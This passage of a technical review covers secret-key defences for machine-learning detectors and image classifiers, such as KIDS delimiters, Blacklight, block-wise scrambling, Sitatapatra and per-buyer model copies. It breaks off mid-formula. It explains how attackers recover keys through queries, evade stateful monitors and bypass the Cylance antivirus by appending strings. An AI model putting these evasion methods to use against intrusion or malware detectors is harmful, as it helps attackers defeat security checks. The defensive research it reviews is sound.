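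While looking for the best delimiters, they noticed that each set produced a different vocabulary, and that the words didn't have to make sense to people. A site could therefore choose its delimiters at random and keep them secret. They trained the detector on the same traffic with different sets of delimiters and tested each version on 15 attacks they had generated with Metasploit, a standard security testing tool. Packet scores range from 0 to 100, and the table shows the score of each attack's most suspicious packet.

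| Delimiters | Words learned | Lowest-scoring attack | Harmless packet that scored highest with the web delimiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 chosen for web traffic | 33,000 | 65 | 64 |
| 20 random | 42,000 | 55 | 47 |
| 15 random | 50,000 | 66 | 51 |

Most harmless packets scored below 10, so all three versions could tell the attacks from normal traffic. The random delimiters reduced detection only slightly. But nobody had disguised these attacks, so their high scores under every key don't show that a disguise made for one key would fail under another. The researchers supported that claim with a single simplified example, in which an attacker who knows the delimiters replaces an attack's random filler with familiar words.

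KIDS added word order to the model. In training, it splits the payloads at the secret delimiters and records the words and the transitions from one word to the next. It then splits each new payload in the same way, scores the words and transitions separately, and multiplies the two scores.

A simplified version shows the effect of the key. The word score is the share of words that are new, and the transition score is the share of transitions that are new. The detector has trained on only one request, "page=home&lang=en". An attacker who expects ordinary web delimiters rearranges the request's words into "home=en&page=lang".

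| Secret delimiters | Words in the new request | Word score | Transition score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| = and & | home, en, page, lang | 0 of 4 = 0 | 3 of 3 = 1 | 0 |
| a and e | hom, =, n&p, g, =l, ng | 5 of 6 = 0.83 | 5 of 5 = 1 | 0.83 |

Every word is familiar under the first key, and the product is zero. The same request looks highly anomalous under the second key because only "g" is familiar.

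However, the key makes no difference if the attacker copies a whole normal request. "page=home&lang=en" splits into familiar words whatever the delimiters are, because the detector split the same text in the same way during training. An attacker can therefore pad a packet with complete requests from normal traffic, much as Wang and colleagues padded theirs with page addresses. The key mainly hinders finer blending, such as disguising the attack itself with familiar words.

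Scores can also vary between random keys. In the 2008 tests of the earlier detector, the lowest attack score was 55 with the set of 20 random delimiters and 66 with the set of 15. A site that uses a random key should therefore test the trained detector before relying on it.

### Why 2^98 keys offer little protection

There are about 2^98 ways to choose 20 delimiters from the 256 possible byte values. An attacker who tried a million keys a second would need about 10^16 years to try them all. Mrdovic and Perunicic drew their delimiters from only 119 values, mostly printable characters, but that still allows about 2^74 keys.

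These numbers matter only if the attacker has to guess the whole key at once. The key is a list of 256 yes-or-no entries, one for each byte value. If the detector's output reveals them separately, the attacker needs at most 256 successful tests.

The simplified word score reveals the delimiters in this way. Suppose the detector has learned the word "home", and the attacker sends "home" and a nonsense string with one byte between them. If that byte is a delimiter, the detector finds one familiar word and one new one, so the word score is 0.5. If it isn't, the detector finds one long new word and the score is 1. An attacker who sees only labels can still tell the two cases apart by arranging for the two scores to fall on either side of the threshold.

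Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues (2015), in *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System*, recovered the key with only a small number of queries, both when the attacker could see the anomaly score and when the attacker could see only the label. They found it extremely simple in either case. As with Anagram, the attack works only if the attacker can get feedback from the detector.

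The attacker may not need the complete key. An attacker who has found 19 of the 20 delimiters can split most payloads almost exactly as KIDS does, and so predict their scores fairly well.

With a good cipher, an attacker can't tell when a guess at the key is partly right, but it would be difficult to build a detector like that. Harmless packets are rarely identical to those in training, so the detector has to give similar scores to similar packets. This also lets an attacker change one thing at a time and learn from the result.

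### Watching for suspicious queries

Recovering a key takes many strange packets. Pastrana Portillo accepts that these queries could raise suspicion, since Anagram flags many of them, but points out that the attacker can spread them over a longer period.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) is a more systematic way to catch attackers who query image classifiers. These attackers usually change one image a little at a time, so their queries are very similar. Blacklight compares each query with earlier ones and rejects any that are too similar. Li and colleagues report that it withstood several powerful countermeasures, including an idealised query attack that came close to the efficiency of a white-box attack. They also applied it to text classification.

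In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) showed how to evade Blacklight and similar monitors. Their attacker first sends trial queries to learn how similar two images can be before the monitor rejects a query, much as an attacker could learn Anagram's mask from its responses. The attacker then keeps later queries just far enough apart to avoid rejection. This change raised the success rate of existing attacks from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets.

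Intrusion detectors would be harder to monitor in this way than image classifiers. Thousands of people may load the same web page, so a monitor that rejected similar requests would block ordinary visitors. An attacker looking for KIDS's delimiters also doesn't need to send similar requests, because they can test each byte with a different familiar word and different nonsense. Someone attacking an image classifier usually has to keep submitting versions of the same picture.

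## Image classifiers and forgery detectors with a secret key

From 2018 on, researchers tried secret keys on neural networks that classify images. Most of their experiments used classifiers with ten or more classes, so an attack succeeded if it produced any wrong class. The usual test sets were MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothes in the same format), CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes).

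### Where the key enters

A key can scramble the image before it reaches the network, select some of the features the network computes, or change the labels in the training data. The table gives the number of possible keys for each option at a size that researchers tested.

| What the key decides | Example | Possible keys |
|---|---|---|
| The order of all the pixels | 784 pixels | 784! ≈ 2^6,413 |
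| Which wave patterns in the image to invert | 256 patterns | 2^256 |
| The order of the values in each small block | 48 values | 48! ≈ 2^203 |
| Which values in each small block to invert | 24 of 48 | about 2^45 |
| Which features the final classifier uses | 30 of 1,728 | about 2^215 |
| Which of two groups each class joins in training | 10 classes | 2^10 per classifier |

Selecting features discards information, but the scrambling methods in the first four rows are reversible. With some classifiers, reversible scrambling has no effect at all. Take a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, v · x, and let P be a secret shuffle of the pixels. If training on ordinary images produces the weights v, the same training on shuffled images (starting from zero weights) produces the same weights in shuffled order, Pv. The score of a shuffled image is then

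(Pv) · (Px) = v · x,

which is the score that the image had before. All 784! keys therefore give the same classifier, and the transfer rate between any two of them is 100%. In a larger network that connects every pixel to every unit of its first layer, and draws all its starting weights from the same distribution, shuffling the pixels amounts to choosing a new seed.

Most of the image classifiers in these experiments were convolutional networks, which apply small filters to groups of neighbouring pixels. Shuffling separates the neighbours, so the key changes what the network learns, but shuffling also makes ordinary images harder to classify.

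### Shuffled pixels

Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, proposed the simplest version of this defence. The key fixes a random order for the pixels, and the defender shuffles every image into that order during both training and use. The attacker may know the architecture and the training data, and may see the classifier's answer to any input, but must not see anything inside the system, because they could easily work out the key from the shuffled images. The researchers also wanted every classifier to have its own key, as each self-driving car might.

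Shuffling made classifiers much less accurate on photographs. In 2019, Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues reported in *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* that a single shuffled classifier labelled 53% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 79% for an ordinary one. Training 25 classifiers with different keys and adding up their outputs raised accuracy only to 61%.

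### A classifier for each key

The 2019 design therefore scrambles images more gently and combines several classifiers. It works in four steps:

1. A discrete cosine transform rewrites the image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad shading to fine detail. Each pattern has a coefficient, a number that measures how strongly it appears.
2. The key flips the signs of some coefficients, which swaps light and dark in those patterns. Each classifier has its own key, which affects only one quarter of the coefficients: those for fine vertical, horizontal or diagonal detail. The quarter that holds the broad shading stays as it was.
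3. The reverse transform turns the coefficients back into an image. A network trained with that key then gives a probability for each class.
4. The system adds up the probabilities from all the networks and chooses the class with the highest total.

If W is the transform and P the sign flips, each network receives W⁻¹PWx instead of the image x. For an image with only two pixels, valued 10 and 6, W could replace the values with their average, 8, and half their difference, 2. Flipping the sign of the 2 and applying W⁻¹ gives pixels of 6 and 10. In a full image, the key flips the signs of some of the patterns in its quarter, so a change that an attacker designs for the original image reaches the network in a different form.

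On CIFAR-10, each key had 256 bits, and the largest version of the system combined 15 networks. Taran and colleagues tested the system with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that makes a classifier err. They used three variants, which limit the overall change, the number of altered pixels, and the largest change to any pixel. All three fooled an ordinary classifier on almost every image. The table gives the keyed system's accuracy on 1,000 test images.

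| Dataset | Ordinary classifier, no attack | Keyed, no attack | Keyed, small overall change | Keyed, few pixels | Keyed, small change per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.0% | 99.5% | 95.3% | 82.6% | 97.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.5% | 92.6% | 91.4% | 90.1% | 91.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.0% | 80.8% | 79.1% | 76.7% | 79.1% |

The few-pixel attack did best on MNIST because it made changes as strong as the pen strokes. *Machine learning through cryptographic glasses* (2020) extends the design by first replacing pixels that stand out sharply from their neighbours. Against this version, the same attack succeeded on only about 2.5% to 5.5% of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images.

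These results are weak evidence that the keys helped. In the 2020 paper, the attacker trained one ordinary classifier, made examples that fooled it, and replayed them against the keyed system. The attacker was assumed to know everything except the keys, but the attack used none of that knowledge, so it was not adaptive. The researchers also replayed the examples against a second ordinary classifier with the same architecture and training data but different starting weights. The attack transferred poorly to this classifier too, on all three datasets, so a new seed gave much of the protection without any key.

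The choice of attack probably explains this. The Carlini–Wagner attack has a setting for how confidently wrong the classifier must be, and the researchers set it to zero, so the search could stop just past the first classifier's boundary. The toy malware file with three added lines similarly evaded one instance but not the strictest. An attacker who wants the evasion to transfer would choose a larger change.

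Another test in the 2020 paper came closer to an adaptive attack. The attacker trained a complete multi-channel system with their own keys, made adversarial examples against it, and replayed them against a system with different keys. At most about 0.5% succeeded. The attack changed only one, three or five of an image's 1,024 pixels, but it was fairly effective when aimed directly at unprotected networks, with error rates of roughly 35% to 80%. The researchers did not repeat the test between keyed systems with an attack that could change every pixel.

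### Public transformations and secret keys

The 2019 experiments included a version with no secret. Instead of flipping signs in the three quarters of fine detail, Taran and colleagues set all the coefficients in one quarter to zero for each of three networks. The quarters were fixed and the same for everyone. This version classified 72.9% to 76.7% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 74.3% to 77.6% for three networks with secret sign flips. On MNIST, the two versions differed by at most about two percentage points. Against this attack, a known change to the images worked almost as well as a secret one.

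Attacks sometimes transfer better than this between transformed models. Researchers who compared 15 MNIST models, 14 of them trained on reversibly transformed images, found that 49.53% of one attack's examples transferred on average. Keeping the transformation secret would not stop someone from replaying those examples, because they don't need to know which transformation the target uses.

Public transformations and secret keys need different tests. If the transformation is public, the attacker can train a model with it and attack through it directly. A low transfer rate from an ordinary model does not measure that attack, so it gives little reason to trust the transformation. A secret key prevents that attack, so the relevant transfer rate is between models with different keys, after the attacker has searched for changes that work under many keys at once. A high transfer rate is evidence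 against either defence, because it means the decision boundary has hardly moved.

The number of transformations matters too. If there are 14 known transformations, an attacker can train a model for each and search for one change that makes them all fail. Nobody can do that for 2^256 keys, but training on a sample of a few dozen may be enough if most keys produce similar decision boundaries.

### Scrambling small blocks

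AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, looked for a way to scramble images that would work on larger photographs. In their tests, shuffling all the pixels reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 95% to 65% on CIFAR-10 and from 74% to 10% on ImageNet. Their method divides each image into small squares and scrambles every square the same way. The squares stay in place, so a network can still learn larger shapes.

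A square of four by four pixels contains 48 colour values, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. AprilPyone and Kiya tried three ways of scrambling these values. The first shuffles all 48. The second inverts half of them, replacing a value v with 255 − v. The third encrypts half of them, replacing each value with a number from a lookup table made with a cipher.

The main attack was projected gradient descent, which adjusts the whole image in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. It could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images and the share of correctly classified images that the classifier got wrong after the attack.

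| Scrambling | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 evasion | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 100% | 73.7% | 100% |
| Shuffling | 91.8% | 3.3% | 72.4% | 5.7% |
| Inversion | 93.4% | 4.6% | 72.6% | 6.6% |
| Encryption | 92.3% | 2.0% | 72.2% | 3.8% |

The attacker in these tests knew the method and had the network's parameters, but scrambled images with a guessed key. AprilPyone and Kiya also assumed that the attacker never sees an output computed with the right key, which excludes the kind of attack that recovered the keys of Anagram and KIDS. But in one of the two uses they propose, a provider keeps the key and classifies other people's images with it, so everyone who submits an image receives such an output.

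On CIFAR-10 images under attack, the encryption version of the keyed network classified 91.5% correctly, compared with 46.4% for a fast form of adversarial training. But adversarial training has no secret, so its attacker knew everything about the model, while the keyed network's attacker lacked the key. The gap therefore reflects the value of secrecy under these assumptions as well as any difference in robustness.

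Longer keys did not make the method safer. Increasing the squares from 4 to 16 pixels a side raises the number of inversion keys from about 2^45 to about 2^763, but on CIFAR-10 it also raised the evasion rate from 4.6% to 99.0%. This may be because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, and can adapt them more easily to a pattern that repeats every four pixels than to one that repeats every sixteen. With large squares, the network may learn features that work whichever values are inverted, so an attacker could succeed with the wrong key.

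### Guessing the key and averaging over guesses

AprilPyone and Kiya also tried attacks designed for their method. The table gives the evasion rates on CIFAR-10 with squares of four by four pixels.

| Attack | Shuffling | Inversion | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try random keys on a batch of images | 4.5% | 3.8% | 1.2% |
| Improve a guessed key step by step | 3.7% | 77.8% | 3.3% |
| Average over 30 guessed keys | 1.7% | 1.6% | 5.2% |
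| Train a substitute with another key | 5.1% | 1.5% | 6.4% |

The step-by-step search starts with a random key and measures the network's accuracy on 128 images scrambled with that key. It then swaps two entries of the key and keeps the swap if accuracy improves. A key with 48 entries has 1,128 possible swaps, so ten rounds need about 11,000 checks. That was enough to defeat the inversion version, even though it has 32 trillion possible keys. As with KIDS, the attacker could improve the key one part at a time instead of guessing all of it at once.

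The search failed against shuffling partly because it started from a poor guess. A random guess at the order puts only one of the 48 values in the right place on average. A random guess at which values the key inverts is right for about half of them, so the network's accuracy may already respond to small improvements. The encryption version also starts from a guess that is half right, so its resistance must have another cause. Perhaps the lookup table scatters neighbouring values so widely that adjusting an image gradually is hard even with most of the key.

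AprilPyone and Kiya point out that the search needs the network's parameters. An attacker who can only submit ordinary images to a service cannot choose the key it uses, so cannot run this search. But their method is also meant to cover cases where the network has been stolen.

Averaging over guessed keys comes from attacks on detectors that use fresh randomness. At each step, the attacker works out how to change the image under each of many keys, then makes the change that helps most on average. AprilPyone and Kiya appear to have run the stolen network with 30 keys that it was not trained for. A network works badly under most wrong keys, so the changes worked out from it are poor, and averaging them need not produce a good one. A stronger attacker would train a working network for each guessed key.

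MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) took that step in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings*. They accepted that carefully designed adaptive attacks could get past the earlier block-wise defence, and cited a study concluding that cryptographic principles alone were not enough. In their own tests, the earlier defence classified 67.0% of attacked ImageNet images correctly when the attacker didn't use a key, but only 10.1% when the attacker used a guessed key under the threat model that its designers had stated.

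The new design starts with a public network already trained on ImageNet. For each key, the defender retrains only the first layer and the final classifier on images with shuffled blocks, which takes one pass through the training data. The rest stays unchanged and public. With five keys, the system picks one at random for each image. This design classified 71.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 80.2% for the public network alone.

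An attacker who ignored the keys and attacked the public network reduced accuracy to 64.7%. An attacker who retrained the public network with one guessed key reduced it only to about 70%. Knowing about the defence did not help by itself, because an attack built with the wrong key relied less on what the real system and the public network had in common. A defender who reported only the second result would have overstated the protection.

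Averaging helped the attacker more. With one guessed key, 8.5% of the examples succeeded, rising to 10.9% with three keys and 14.8% with five. These rates are low, but they were still rising at the largest number tested, and preparing another key takes little effort. MaungMaung and colleagues called for further tests against adaptive attacks.

### Picking features in forgery detectors

Forgery detectors are closer to the two-way detectors in the earlier cases. They check a photograph for traces of editing, and the attacker wants a manipulated picture to pass as an original. In *Effectiveness of Random Deep Feature Selection for Securing Image Manipulation Detectors*, Barni, Nowroozi and colleagues (2019) kept the part of a trained neural network that computes features from an image. A secret key selects K of the N features, and the defender trains a new final classifier on those alone.

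They cut small grey patches from the 8,156 photographs in the RAISE collection and trained detectors for three kinds of editing: resizing, smoothing with a median filter and local contrast enhancement. The detectors used two network designs, BayarNet2016 (1,728 features) and BarniNet2018 (3,200 features). For each value of K, they averaged the results over 50 random selections.

The attacker knew the original network completely but didn't know that the defender had replaced its final classifier, so the attacks were not adaptive. They succeeded against the original network at least 98% of the time. The table shows the results for one of them, an iterative gradient attack, on the resizing task.

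| Network | Features used | Accuracy without attack | Attacked forgeries still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayarNet2016 | All 1,728 | 98.0% | 0.6% |
| BayarNet2016 | 30 | 97.0% | 43.4% |
| BayarNet2016 | 10 | 95.0% | 55.7% |
| BarniNet2018 | All 3,200 | 100% | 75.2% |
| BarniNet2018 | 30 | 92.7% | 65.5% |
| BarniNet2018 | 10 | 78.6% | 59.9% |

With BayarNet2016, selecting 30 features helped the detector catch many more attacked forgeries and made it only slightly worse without an attack, although it still missed more than half of the attacked forgeries. With BarniNet2018, retraining the final classifier on part of the original data was enough to stop three quarters of the attacks, and removing features as well made the detector worse both with and without an attack. The benefit of the key therefore depended on whether the attack transferred to a retrained classifier, which a defender can't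 know before seeing the attack.

The keys had little overlap, since two random selections of 30 features from 1,728 share only 30 × 30 ÷ 1,728 ≈ 0.5 features on average. This did not prevent evasion, because an attack on the pixels can shift many features at once. If most of the 1,728 features move towards the values typical of originals, most of the 30 that the key selects probably will too.

Barni and colleagues also replaced the final classifier with a support vector machine. They expected the change of model to reduce transfer even when all the features were used, and it often did. But with BayarNet2016 and median filtering, it made one attack more successful. The support vector machine detected only 5.0% of the attacked forgeries, compared with 39.7% for the retrained network. Selecting 30 features raised the support vector machine's detection rate to 50.7%.

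The researchers proposed testing an attacker who knows about the selection and targets the average of many randomly selected detectors. If the attack already shifts most features, that attacker could push them further in the same direction until nearly any selection of 30 features gives the wrong answer.

### Hidden training labels

Only experiments support the designs above. In *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019) proposed a design with a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee depends on an assumption they could only test by experiment.

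The ensemble consists of M classifiers that each answer plus or minus. For each classifier, the defender randomly assigns every class to plus or minus and trains the classifier to tell the two groups apart. The defender keeps these assignments secret. Each class's code is the row of answers that a perfect ensemble would give for it. The example below has eight classifiers and invented codes.

| Class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
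|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | + | + | − | + | − | − | + | − |
| Dog | − | + | + | − | − | + | + | − |
| Frog | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | − |
| Ship | − | + | − | − | + | − | − | + |

To classify an image, the ensemble finds the class whose code is closest to the eight answers. If the answers differ from that code in fewer than Mr places, where M is the number of answers and r is a threshold, the ensemble outputs that class. Otherwise it outputs no class. With r = 0.25, it tolerates one difference in eight.

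The codes for cat and dog differ in four places. An attacker who wants a cat to pass as a dog has to change at least three of those four answers and leave nearly all the other answers unchanged. Changing only two gives a row that is two places from both codes, so the ensemble abstains and the attack fails. The attacker sees only the final output and doesn't know which classifiers treat cats and dogs differently.

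The proof starts from a single classifier that puts the attacker's original class on one side and the target class on the other, with the remaining classes assigned to sides at random. Shi and colleagues assume that no single permissible change to an image flips the classifier under nearly all of these assignments. The probability δ that even the best change fails may shrink as the number of classes N grows, but only more slowly than any fixed power of 1/N.

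The step from one classifier to the ensemble is short. For any given classifier, the two classes are on the same side half the time, and the attacker then may not need to change anything. The other half of the time, the attack succeeds with probability at most 1 − δ. Each answer therefore matches the target's code with probability at most

½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − δ) = 1 − δ/2.

The attacker needs more than a share 1 − r of the M answers to match. If r is below δ/2, a standard bound on sums of independent events gives

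P(success) ≤ exp(−2M(δ/2 − r)²)

for one target class. With 200 classifiers, δ = 0.4 and r = 0.05, the bound is e⁻⁹, or about 0.01%. If δ is only 0.1, the exponent is zero and there is no guarantee. If the attacker will accept any wrong class, the bound has to be multiplied by N − 1.

The threshold r is hard to choose because it must be higher than the classifiers' error rate on ordinary images, or the ensemble will abstain on too many of them, but lower than δ/2. Shi and colleagues say this makes the design a poor match for adversarial training, which lowers the individual classifiers' accuracy on ordinary images and so requires a higher threshold.

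The guarantee covers an attacker who chooses all the queries in advance, receives the answers and then produces one altered image. It doesn't cover an attacker who uses each answer to choose the next query, as most query attacks do. The proof that the answers reveal almost nothing about any single classifier also seems to assume too much, because it treats every row of plus and minus answers as equally likely. For an image that resembles a cat, rows close to the cat code are much more likely, since the classifiers were trained to give them. A query close to the threshold for abstaining could therefore reveal more than the formula allows.

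Shi and colleagues tested the assumption on CIFAR-10 with 40 randomly labelled classifiers. They altered images to fool an ordinary ten-class network and counted how often each one flipped the random classifiers. For most pairs of classes, the results were consistent with the assumption. When the target was the frog class, however, many images flipped the classifiers almost every time, so an attacker who can choose the target would do better by choosing frogs. The researchers suggest that frogs look so unlike the other nine classes that the networks learn to recognise them separately whatever group they are in.

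This test was not adaptive either. With ten classes, fixing the original and target classes leaves eight, which the defender can assign in only 2^8 = 256 ways. An attacker could train a classifier for each assignment and look for a change to the image that flips nearly all of their decisions. Shi and colleagues also tested the whole ensemble against an attacker who trained a substitute model over ten rounds of queries, and report good accuracy at low thresholds. But the substitute network had only two layers, and the attack changed each image in a single step.

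The design also depends on having many classes. A malware detector has only two, harmless and malicious. These are the attacker's target and original classes, so none are left to assign at random. Every useful classifier in the ensemble therefore has the same task and differs only in its seed. A defender could create more classes by dividing files into families and hiding how each classifier groups them. But a malicious file would evade detection by resembling any harmless family, so the attacker could choose the easiest one, as with the frogs.

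## A different model copy for each device or customer

Attackers can buy a detector and run it on their own computers, where they can test altered files as often as they like and, with enough skill, read its parameters. The seller does not see these tests, so it cannot watch for suspicious queries. If every customer has the same copy, a file that evades the attacker's copy will evade all the others too.

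### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security firm, published a way to evade Cylance PROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs. They had reverse-engineered the product and found that it relied heavily on the text strings in a file and strongly favoured files associated with one video game. Adding strings from the game to the end of a malicious program often made the product classify it as safe, as adding office text did with the toy detector.

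According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the method worked on all of the ten most common malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives a success rate of about 85%, compared with 50% in Cylance's own tests. The center considered the attacker's effort low at either rate. Once Skylight had done the analysis, unskilled attackers could use the same method against any customer without rewriting their malware.

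Cylance sent all its customers an automatic update three days after it learned of the problem, although SecurityWeek reported that the company downplayed the impact. The update removed the most easily manipulated features and added checks for tampering. The CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could still find similar tricks using the remaining features.

A different seed for each customer would probably not have prevented the bypass. Every copy would have learned from the same training files to treat the game's strings as a sign that a file is safe, or would have inherited that behaviour from the same design. A key that excluded different strings from each copy's input might have limited the damage.

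### A key inside the network

In *Sitatapatra*, Shumailov, Gao and colleagues (2019) considered a similar problem with security cameras. An attacker can't easily experiment on the camera in a bank vault, but may be able to buy a cheap home camera that runs the same network. Their system gives each copy of the network a key and uses that key in two ways.

The first is an alarm. Each layer of a neural network outputs numbers called activations. The key specifies a polynomial f and a limit t, and training penalises the network whenever an activation a gives f(a) > t. After training, ordinary images rarely produce such activations, so the network treats them as a sign of attack. The main test used these two keys:

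Copy 1: 2a² + 3a + 5 < 6

Copy 2: 0.1a² − a + 2 < 3

Activations in these networks are never negative, so the first key allows values up to about 0.28 and the second up to about 10.9.

The key also seeds a set of random numbers between 0 and 1, which strengthen or weaken different parts of each layer's output. The rest of the network has to adapt to these numbers during training. Shumailov and colleagues hoped this would lead the copies to different solutions, so that a change designed for one would not work on another.

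The researchers made adversarial examples on copy 1 and replayed them on copy 2. The table gives the results for ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. Without an attack, both copies classified more than 90% of the images correctly.

| Attack | Accuracy of copy 1 | Accuracy of copy 2 | Flagged by copy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change | 3.8% | 77.3% | 7.6% |
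| Projected gradient descent | 7.4% | 60.9% | 0.3% |
| One step, 5% of the pixel range | 30.2% | 44.7% | 0.8% |
| One step, 15% of the pixel range | 11.5% | 24.0% | 93.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 2.7% | 20.6% | 95.5% |

Small changes often failed to fool the second copy. Large changes usually fooled it but set off the alarm. The defence was weakest against medium-sized changes. A single step of 5% cut the second copy's accuracy by more than half but set off the alarm on fewer than one image in a hundred.

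It is less clear whether the keys reduced transfer. Two ordinary ResNet18 networks with different starting weights gave similar results. The second network correctly classified 88.2% of the DeepFool examples and 15.0% of the Carlini–Wagner examples. The comparison is uneven because DeepFool made changes about five times as large on the keyed network, but the alarm seems to be the main benefit. The attacks were also not adaptive, and a buyer who knew about the alarm could try to keep activations low.

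The keys can also help identify the copy an attacker practised on. Shumailov and colleagues made adversarial examples on copies with four different keys and trained a separate classifier to recognise which copy each came from. The classifier was right about 72% of the time when all the examples came from the single-step attack, and 40% of the time when they came from three kinds of attack. Guessing among four copies would be right about 25% of the time, and a seller with thousands of copies would have a much harder task.

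The alarm and the random scaling added 0.6% to 7.5% to the arithmetic needed for each image, depending on the network.

### How many different copies are enough

The larger cost is training. Shumailov and colleagues thought a manufacturer could afford a separate key for each bank, but not for each camera that sells for a few dollars. For the mass market they suggested several dozen families of devices, each with its own key, as some makers of pay-TV smartcards had done.

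A short calculation shows what this achieves. Suppose there are F families of equal size, and the transfer rate between any two of them is T. An evasive input made on one device then works on this share of all devices:

1/F + (1 − 1/F) × T.

| Transfer rate between families | 1 family | 40 families | A key for every device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 22% | about 20% |
| 1% | 100% | 3.5% | about 1% |

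With a transfer rate of 20%, going from 40 families to millions of separate keys adds almost no protection. The manufacturer would gain more by making the families less alike.

Choosing different keys doesn't guarantee the copies will differ. Shumailov and colleagues also tested the key 2a² + 4a + 5 < 6, which allows activations up to about 0.22, compared with 0.28 for copy 1. Examples made on the copy with this lower limit worked almost as well on copy 1, but not the other way round. Keys with stricter limits detected attacks better but made the network harder to train, which further reduces the number of useful keys.

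### One key for each ImageNet model

Training a large network from scratch for every device would be impractical. In *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model*, MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) therefore started from a public network and retrained it once for each key, using images with shuffled blocks. They intended each phone or car to have its own key.

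They compared two kinds of retraining. Full retraining adjusts all 87 million parameters. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small additional set, about 1.4 million here.

The test of transfer between keys simulated an attacker who retrains the public network with a guessed key, makes adversarial examples against the retrained network, and tries them on a copy with the real key. Someone who has extracted one device's model is in much the same position against all the other devices. The attacks could change each colour value by up to about 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table gives accuracy on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

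| Retraining | Block width in pixels | No attack | Attack made on the public network | Attack made with another key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4 | 83.4% | 78.8% | 81.5% |
| Full | 16 | 82.0% | 78.7% | 79.6% |
| LoRA | 4 | 81.1% | 78.4% | 51.6% |
| LoRA | 8 | 79.9% | 78.7% | 7.6% |
| LoRA | 16 | 79.7% | 79.0% | 0.7% |

Among images that a copy classified correctly before the attack, the transfer rate between fully retrained copies was about 2% to 3%. Between LoRA copies, it was about 36% with the smallest blocks and 99% with the largest. The largest blocks allow by far the most keys, but they gave the LoRA copies almost no protection.

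MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that LoRA doesn't let the network's first layer adapt fully to the shuffling. The copies may then process shuffled images in nearly the same way whatever the key. A defender who tested only attacks made on the public network would have missed this similarity, because the LoRA copies resisted those attacks as well as the fully retrained copies did.

The result for full retraining is encouraging, but it comes from a test against an attacker with only one other key. Averaging over several guessed keys helped the attacker against the same group's earlier design, so it would be an obvious next test.

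### Deliberately different copies for buyers

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, avoided retraining altogether. Their attacker is a buyer who can query one copy about a million times, seeing only the labels it outputs, but gets only a few attempts at another buyer's copy. They assume the seller runs the model on its own server or protects it with special hardware, so the attacker cannot read the parameters and is weaker than one who can.

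The seller trains one network M and adds a small component Rᵢ to the copy for buyer i. For an image x, the copy's class scores are

M(x) + Rᵢ(x),

rescaled to add up to one. The component compares the image with secret patterns that the seller generates from a seed for that buyer. Its scores change steeply from place to place, so an attacker who looks for the quickest way to change the label tends to exploit the component. The resulting image is unlikely to fool another copy, which has different patterns. The researchers call these artificial weak points attractors.

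The table gives transfer rates for three attacks that use only labels, on CIFAR-10 and on a set of German traffic signs.

| How the copies differ | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed only | 5.5%, 5.8%, 27.0% | 5.4%, 7.0%, 7.8% |
| Attractors only | 3.7%, 2.5%, 9.2% | 0.7%, 0.5%, 8.4% |
| Seed and attractors | 3.7%, 2.5%, 5.3% | 0.7%, 0.1%, 2.3% |

Changing only the seed already gave low rates for most of these attacks. But label-only attacks of this type generally look for the smallest change to the input that works, so an attacker who accepted a larger change would probably do better, as with the Carlini–Wagner tests of keyed image classifiers.

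Attractors reduced accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 96.3% to 94.5%. They also depend on the attacker not being able to read the copy's parameters, because someone who could might remove Rᵢ and attack M, which every buyer has.

Zhang and colleagues also tried adding a secretly shuffled version of the network's own class scores, which requires no extra component. Transfer rates were higher, at 20.5% to 34.0% on CIFAR-10. The number of ways to order the classes also limits the number of copies. Ten classes allow about 3.6 million copies, but a malware detector with two classes could have only two. The researchers suggest adding dummy classes in such cases.

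### Attackers who pool their copies

An attacker can buy several copies under different names. Zhang and colleagues tested a collusion attack in which the attacker averages the scores of all the copies they hold and searches for images that fool the average. The attacker keeps only those that also fool each copy separately, then tries them on a new copy. The researchers assumed in this test that the attacker had recovered the parameters.

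For n copies that share the network M, the average before rescaling is

M(x) + (R₁(x) + … + Rₙ(x)) ÷ n.

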